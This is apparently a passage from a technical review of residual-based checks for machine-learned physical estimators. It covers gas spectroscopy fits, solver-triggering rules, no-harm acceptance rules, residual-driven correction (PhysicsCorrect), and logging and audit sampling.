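In the first five tests, the search replaced useless estimates with temperatures within 6% of the truth and carbon dioxide fractions within about 10%. The team helped the search by limiting it to a plausible range, such as 100 to 1,000 K for the colder gas. They also chose the threshold, usually 0.15, after testing it on various cases and finding that it kept most errors below 10%, a check that requires known answers. The program used to check the estimates, Radis, had also simulated the five spectra, so the tests contained no error in the physics.

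In the sixth test, a program called HAPI produced the spectrum, while Radis still checked the estimate. The first estimate, 1,500.3 K, was almost exactly right, but its score was 0.685 with Radis, compared with 0.0015 with HAPI. The alarm fired, and the search made the estimate worse. The temperature ended 130 K too low, and the estimated carbon dioxide fraction fell from the correct 0.060 to 0.044.

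The final answer is clearly a worse estimate of the gas, although Kang and colleagues call it more physically reasonable because it fits Radis better. Its score of 0.578 was still far above the threshold, so a system in use should withhold such an answer.

The search also took nearly 1,800 simulations for the colder gas, with three in each of its 588 iterations. A conventional search over two unknowns would probably need far fewer.

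### Calling a solver during a simulation

Some estimators predict how a field changes over time by using each prediction as the input for the next. Small errors can then build up over hundreds of steps. Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, used a running average of the equation residual to decide when a classical solver should step in:

η_t = a r̂_t + (1 − a) η_{t−1}

Here r̂_t is the size of the residual at step t divided by the size of the predicted field, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old residuals lose influence. Suppose a is 0.2, the threshold is 0.032 and the residual has been steady at 0.01. If it jumps to 0.05 and stays there, the average rises to 0.018, 0.024, 0.030 and then 0.034, which triggers the solver at the fourth step. A single residual of 0.05 would raise the average only to 0.018, too low to trigger the solver.

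Roy and colleagues studied dissipative systems, in which the solution shrinks over time, as temperature differences do in a cooling object. The raw residual also shrinks, so they divided it by the size of the field. A fixed threshold still often reacted too late in the later stages of a run, so they replaced it with an adaptive one. On six equations, including those for heat and fluid flow, they report that the method limited the growth of errors in long runs and remained far faster than the solver alone. They did not test chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly.

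A solver that continues from the current prediction starts with that prediction's errors. Its steps satisfy the equations, so the residual falls even if the starting state was wrong. In a dissipative system those errors often fade, but in a chaotic one they would grow. It is safer to save earlier states and restart the solver from one that precedes the rise in the residual.

### Accepting an estimate only if it beats a baseline

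Katende proposes a no-harm rule, which compares the learned answer with a conventional baseline. The rule calculates an error limit for each:

R = C (r_data + α_eq r_eq + α_bc r_bc + α_opt r_opt + δ)^p

This extends Katende's earlier bound with weights α and a term r_opt, the size of the training loss's gradient, which is large if training stopped too early. The rule accepts the learned answer only if

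R_learn ≤ R_base + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. Otherwise it returns the baseline. If both limits are valid, the error of the chosen answer is at most R_base + ε. The baseline's actual error may be much smaller than its limit, so the rule can still choose the worse answer.

Katende ran 21,000 simulated trials with ε = 0. The task was to recover a source from noisy observations of the field it produces.

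| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and better than the baseline | 1,221 | 5.8% |
| Accepted, but worse | 14 | 0.1% |
| Refused, although better | 11,499 | 54.8% |
| Refused, and no better | 8,266 | 39.4% |

Of the 1,235 accepted answers, 98.9% improved on the baseline, but the rule also refused 90% of the answers that would have improved on it.

The overall acceptance rate of 5.9% depends heavily on how Katende built the trials. In a quarter of them, the learned source and field satisfied the equation together, and the rule accepted 23.5% of these sources. In the rest, Katende added an inconsistency to the field, and the rule accepted none, although about 61% of the learned sources were better than the baseline. Adding observations did not overcome the inconsistency. Katende also created the learned sources by adding artificial errors to the true ones, so acceptance rates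 could be quite different with an actual network.

When ε = 0 and C and p are the same for both answers, the rule picks the answer with the lower weighted total of residuals, whatever the values of C and p. The choice of baseline is therefore critical. In the leak example, a least-squares fit has the lowest possible data residual, so the rule would refuse every estimate that differed from it. Katende's baselines also penalise large coefficients, so a learned answer can fit the data better than they do. Even so, in a test on X-ray-style images, the rule refused a learned image that was more accurate than the baseline.

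The rule also requires computing the baseline for every case, so it saves no computing time. It suits work where the conventional answer is already available and replacing it with a bad estimate would be harmful.

### Whether a lower residual repairs the estimate

Changing an estimate until its residual falls can fail to improve it because, as the residual-floor theorem shows, the correct field itself has a nonzero residual. To test how residual and error change during correction, Jabbary and Ghanavati also trained a corrector to move predicted wing flows towards the reference solutions, then applied it for different numbers of iterations.

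| Iterations | Residual | Mean squared error in horizontal velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 2.44 |
| 15 | 0.620 | 2.58 |

The error fell by 42% in three iterations while the residual rose nearly fivefold, so anyone judging the correction by its residual would have rejected it. The residual also couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising after the error had passed its lowest point.

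The test shows that a field can improve while its residual rises, though only in one trained network without repeated runs. Jabbary and Ghanavati take this as evidence that minimising the residual fails, but the evidence is indirect because minimising it was not the corrector's objective.

Their other experiments suggest that the improvement came from training on correct answers. On the more accurate Transolver network, a similar corrector reduced the squared error by 8% for horizontal velocity, 21% for vertical velocity and 25% for pressure. A version that never received the residual did at least as well in all five training runs. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) feeds the residual to its correcting network, but it too trains every correction step against the true field. Adding a penalty on the residual did not improve the network's accuracy.

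The residual may still be useful for limiting the size of a correction. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested a gate that accepts a correction step only if it does not raise the residual. If the full step fails, the gate halves it up to four times until a step passes. Over 600 Transolver predictions (200 wings and three training runs), the gate accepted the full step in 51% of cases and either a full or shortened step in 99.8%. The accepted step lowered the true error in 89.3% of cases, by a median of 5.8%. For the average of five networks, which was more accurate to begin with, it lowered the error in 74.3% of cases, by a median of 2.6%.

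These results are compatible with the rising residual in the table. The corrector had learned a direction that usually led towards the true answer, and the gate controlled only how far to go. The gate guarantees that the residual won't rise, but not that the error won't. Jabbary and Ghanavati don't report how often the full, ungated step would have lowered the error, so it is unclear whether the gate improved on the corrector alone.

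### A case where residual-driven correction worked

Huang and Perdikaris (2025), in *PhysicsCorrect*, used the residual itself to calculate the correction. Their networks predict the next state of a simulation, û, from the current state. The method finds the correction c that would cancel the residual R if the equation were linear:

Jc = −R(û)

Each entry of the matrix J is the change in one residual per unit change in one predicted value. The corrected state, û + c, becomes the input for the next step.

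For example, suppose a cooling object's temperature above its surroundings, u, starts at 10 degrees and obeys du/dt = −u. With a time step of 0.1, the residual of a predicted next temperature û is (û − 10)/0.1 + û. A prediction of 9.3 has a residual of 2.3. Each degree added to û raises the residual by 11, so the correction that brings the residual to zero is −2.3/11 = −0.21, and the corrected temperature is 9.09. The exact answer is 9.05. The correction reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.04, and the remaining error comes from the size of the time step.

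Huang and Perdikaris found the same pattern in a two-dimensional fluid simulation. One correction cut the relative error from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. When they subtracted the reference solution's residual before correcting, the error fell to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. Users can't do this in practice because they don't have the reference solution, but the result shows that the residual floor caused most of the remaining error.

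Several conditions made this problem easier than the wing flows:

- The current state is an input, and together with the equation it nearly fixes the next one. The wing check has no earlier state, and it has only three residuals for four unknown quantities in each cell.
- The floor was small, because the check used a grid and time step fine enough for the simulation. The wing grid was too coarse for the layer of slow air at the surface.
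- The prediction was already very close, so treating the equation as linear caused little error.

*Residual-based error correction for neural operator accelerated infinite-dimensional Bayesian inverse problems* (2022) describes an earlier method with similar requirements, which also corrects a prediction with one linear solve. If the equations are smooth enough, the corrected prediction's error can be proportional to the square of the original error, so the method helps most when the prediction is already good.

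PhysicsCorrect kept predictions stable for 1,000 steps in the fluid simulation, where the uncorrected networks eventually diverged. It also helped with a chaotic equation, even though J was only approximate. An accurate residual mattered more there than an accurate J.

For many equations, the user can calculate J and its pseudoinverse once in advance, which took 8.74 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid. A run of 200 steps then took 0.90 seconds instead of 0.69, an increase of 30%, although the paper's abstract gives the extra time as under 5%. Time and memory grow steeply with resolution, so the method is hard to use on large three-dimensional grids.

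### Checking the refined estimate

A refined estimate needs a new threshold, because refinement lowers the residual whether or not it lowers the error. A least-squares refit has its own chi-squared threshold, as explained earlier. For other methods, the user can collect cases that triggered the first alarm, refine their estimates, and set the threshold using the cases whose refined estimates proved acceptable. Ordinary cases are less suitable for this because flagged cases are often harder.

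Jabbary and Ghanavati found that error intervals can be too narrow if they are not recalibrated after correction. On a Fourier network whose corrector made some errors larger, the old 90% intervals covered only 78% of the corrected pressures. Recalibration raised coverage to 83% for pressure and from 82% to 89% for vertical velocity. These figures are rough because they come from 15 calibration cases and 15 test cases. On Transolver, where the corrector reduced the errors, the old intervals remained wide enough for pressure and vertical velocity.

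Passing even a new threshold is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable if the search stops as soon as an estimate passes. In the gas tests, four of the five successful searches ended within 10% of their thresholds, as searches with that stopping rule tend to. The refined estimate therefore also needs a check that the search did not use, such as a withheld sensor, a separate range of wavelengths or a better simulator. If the estimate fails that check, the system should withhold the answer instead of searching until something passes.

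### Logging, auditing and recalibrating

A good log lets someone reconstruct each decision later. For every case, flagged or not, it should include:

- the raw readings and operating conditions
- the versions of the estimator, forward model and threshold
- the original estimate and its full residual
- the decision, with any refined or fallback answer and its residual
- the true answer, if it becomes available

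The original estimate matters because refinement can make it worse, as in the sixth gas test. Katende's algorithm also returns each part of the residual separately. This helps diagnose the problem, since a rise in the boundary residual alone suggests a different fault from a rise in every part.

Flagged cases get a second look anyway, but the errors the check misses are among the unflagged ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 estimates, the check flags 575 and misses 20 bad estimates among the other 9,425. A random sample of 200 unflagged cases would contain none of those 20 about 65% of the time. Finding no bad estimates in the sample would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged estimates (about 140) are bad.

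The user can sample more heavily just below the threshold, provided every case has a known chance of selection. Each bad estimate found counts as one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the user verifies one in five of the 1,425 highest-scoring unflagged cases and one in 40 of the other 8,000. If the user finds three bad estimates in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 3 × 5 + 1 × 40 = 55. The single low-scoring case contributes 40 of the 55, so the total is very uncertain. Low-scoring cases still belong in the sample because errors in the null space don't raise the score.

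Verification must be able to detect errors that the check missed. A classical refit that uses the same readings and forward model as the check can share its errors, so at least some of the sampled cases need new evidence, such as data from an extra sensor or a controlled release.

The user should recalibrate after any change to the estimator, the refinement method, the forward model or the sensors, or if sampled cases show that the false alarm rate has drifted. A jump in alarms alone does not justify recalibrating, because a higher threshold would hide the alarms without correcting the errors behind them. If the extra alarms come from good estimates in windier weather, the user can collect new calibration cases in that weather. If the estimator is at fault, the user should retrain it before recalibrating.
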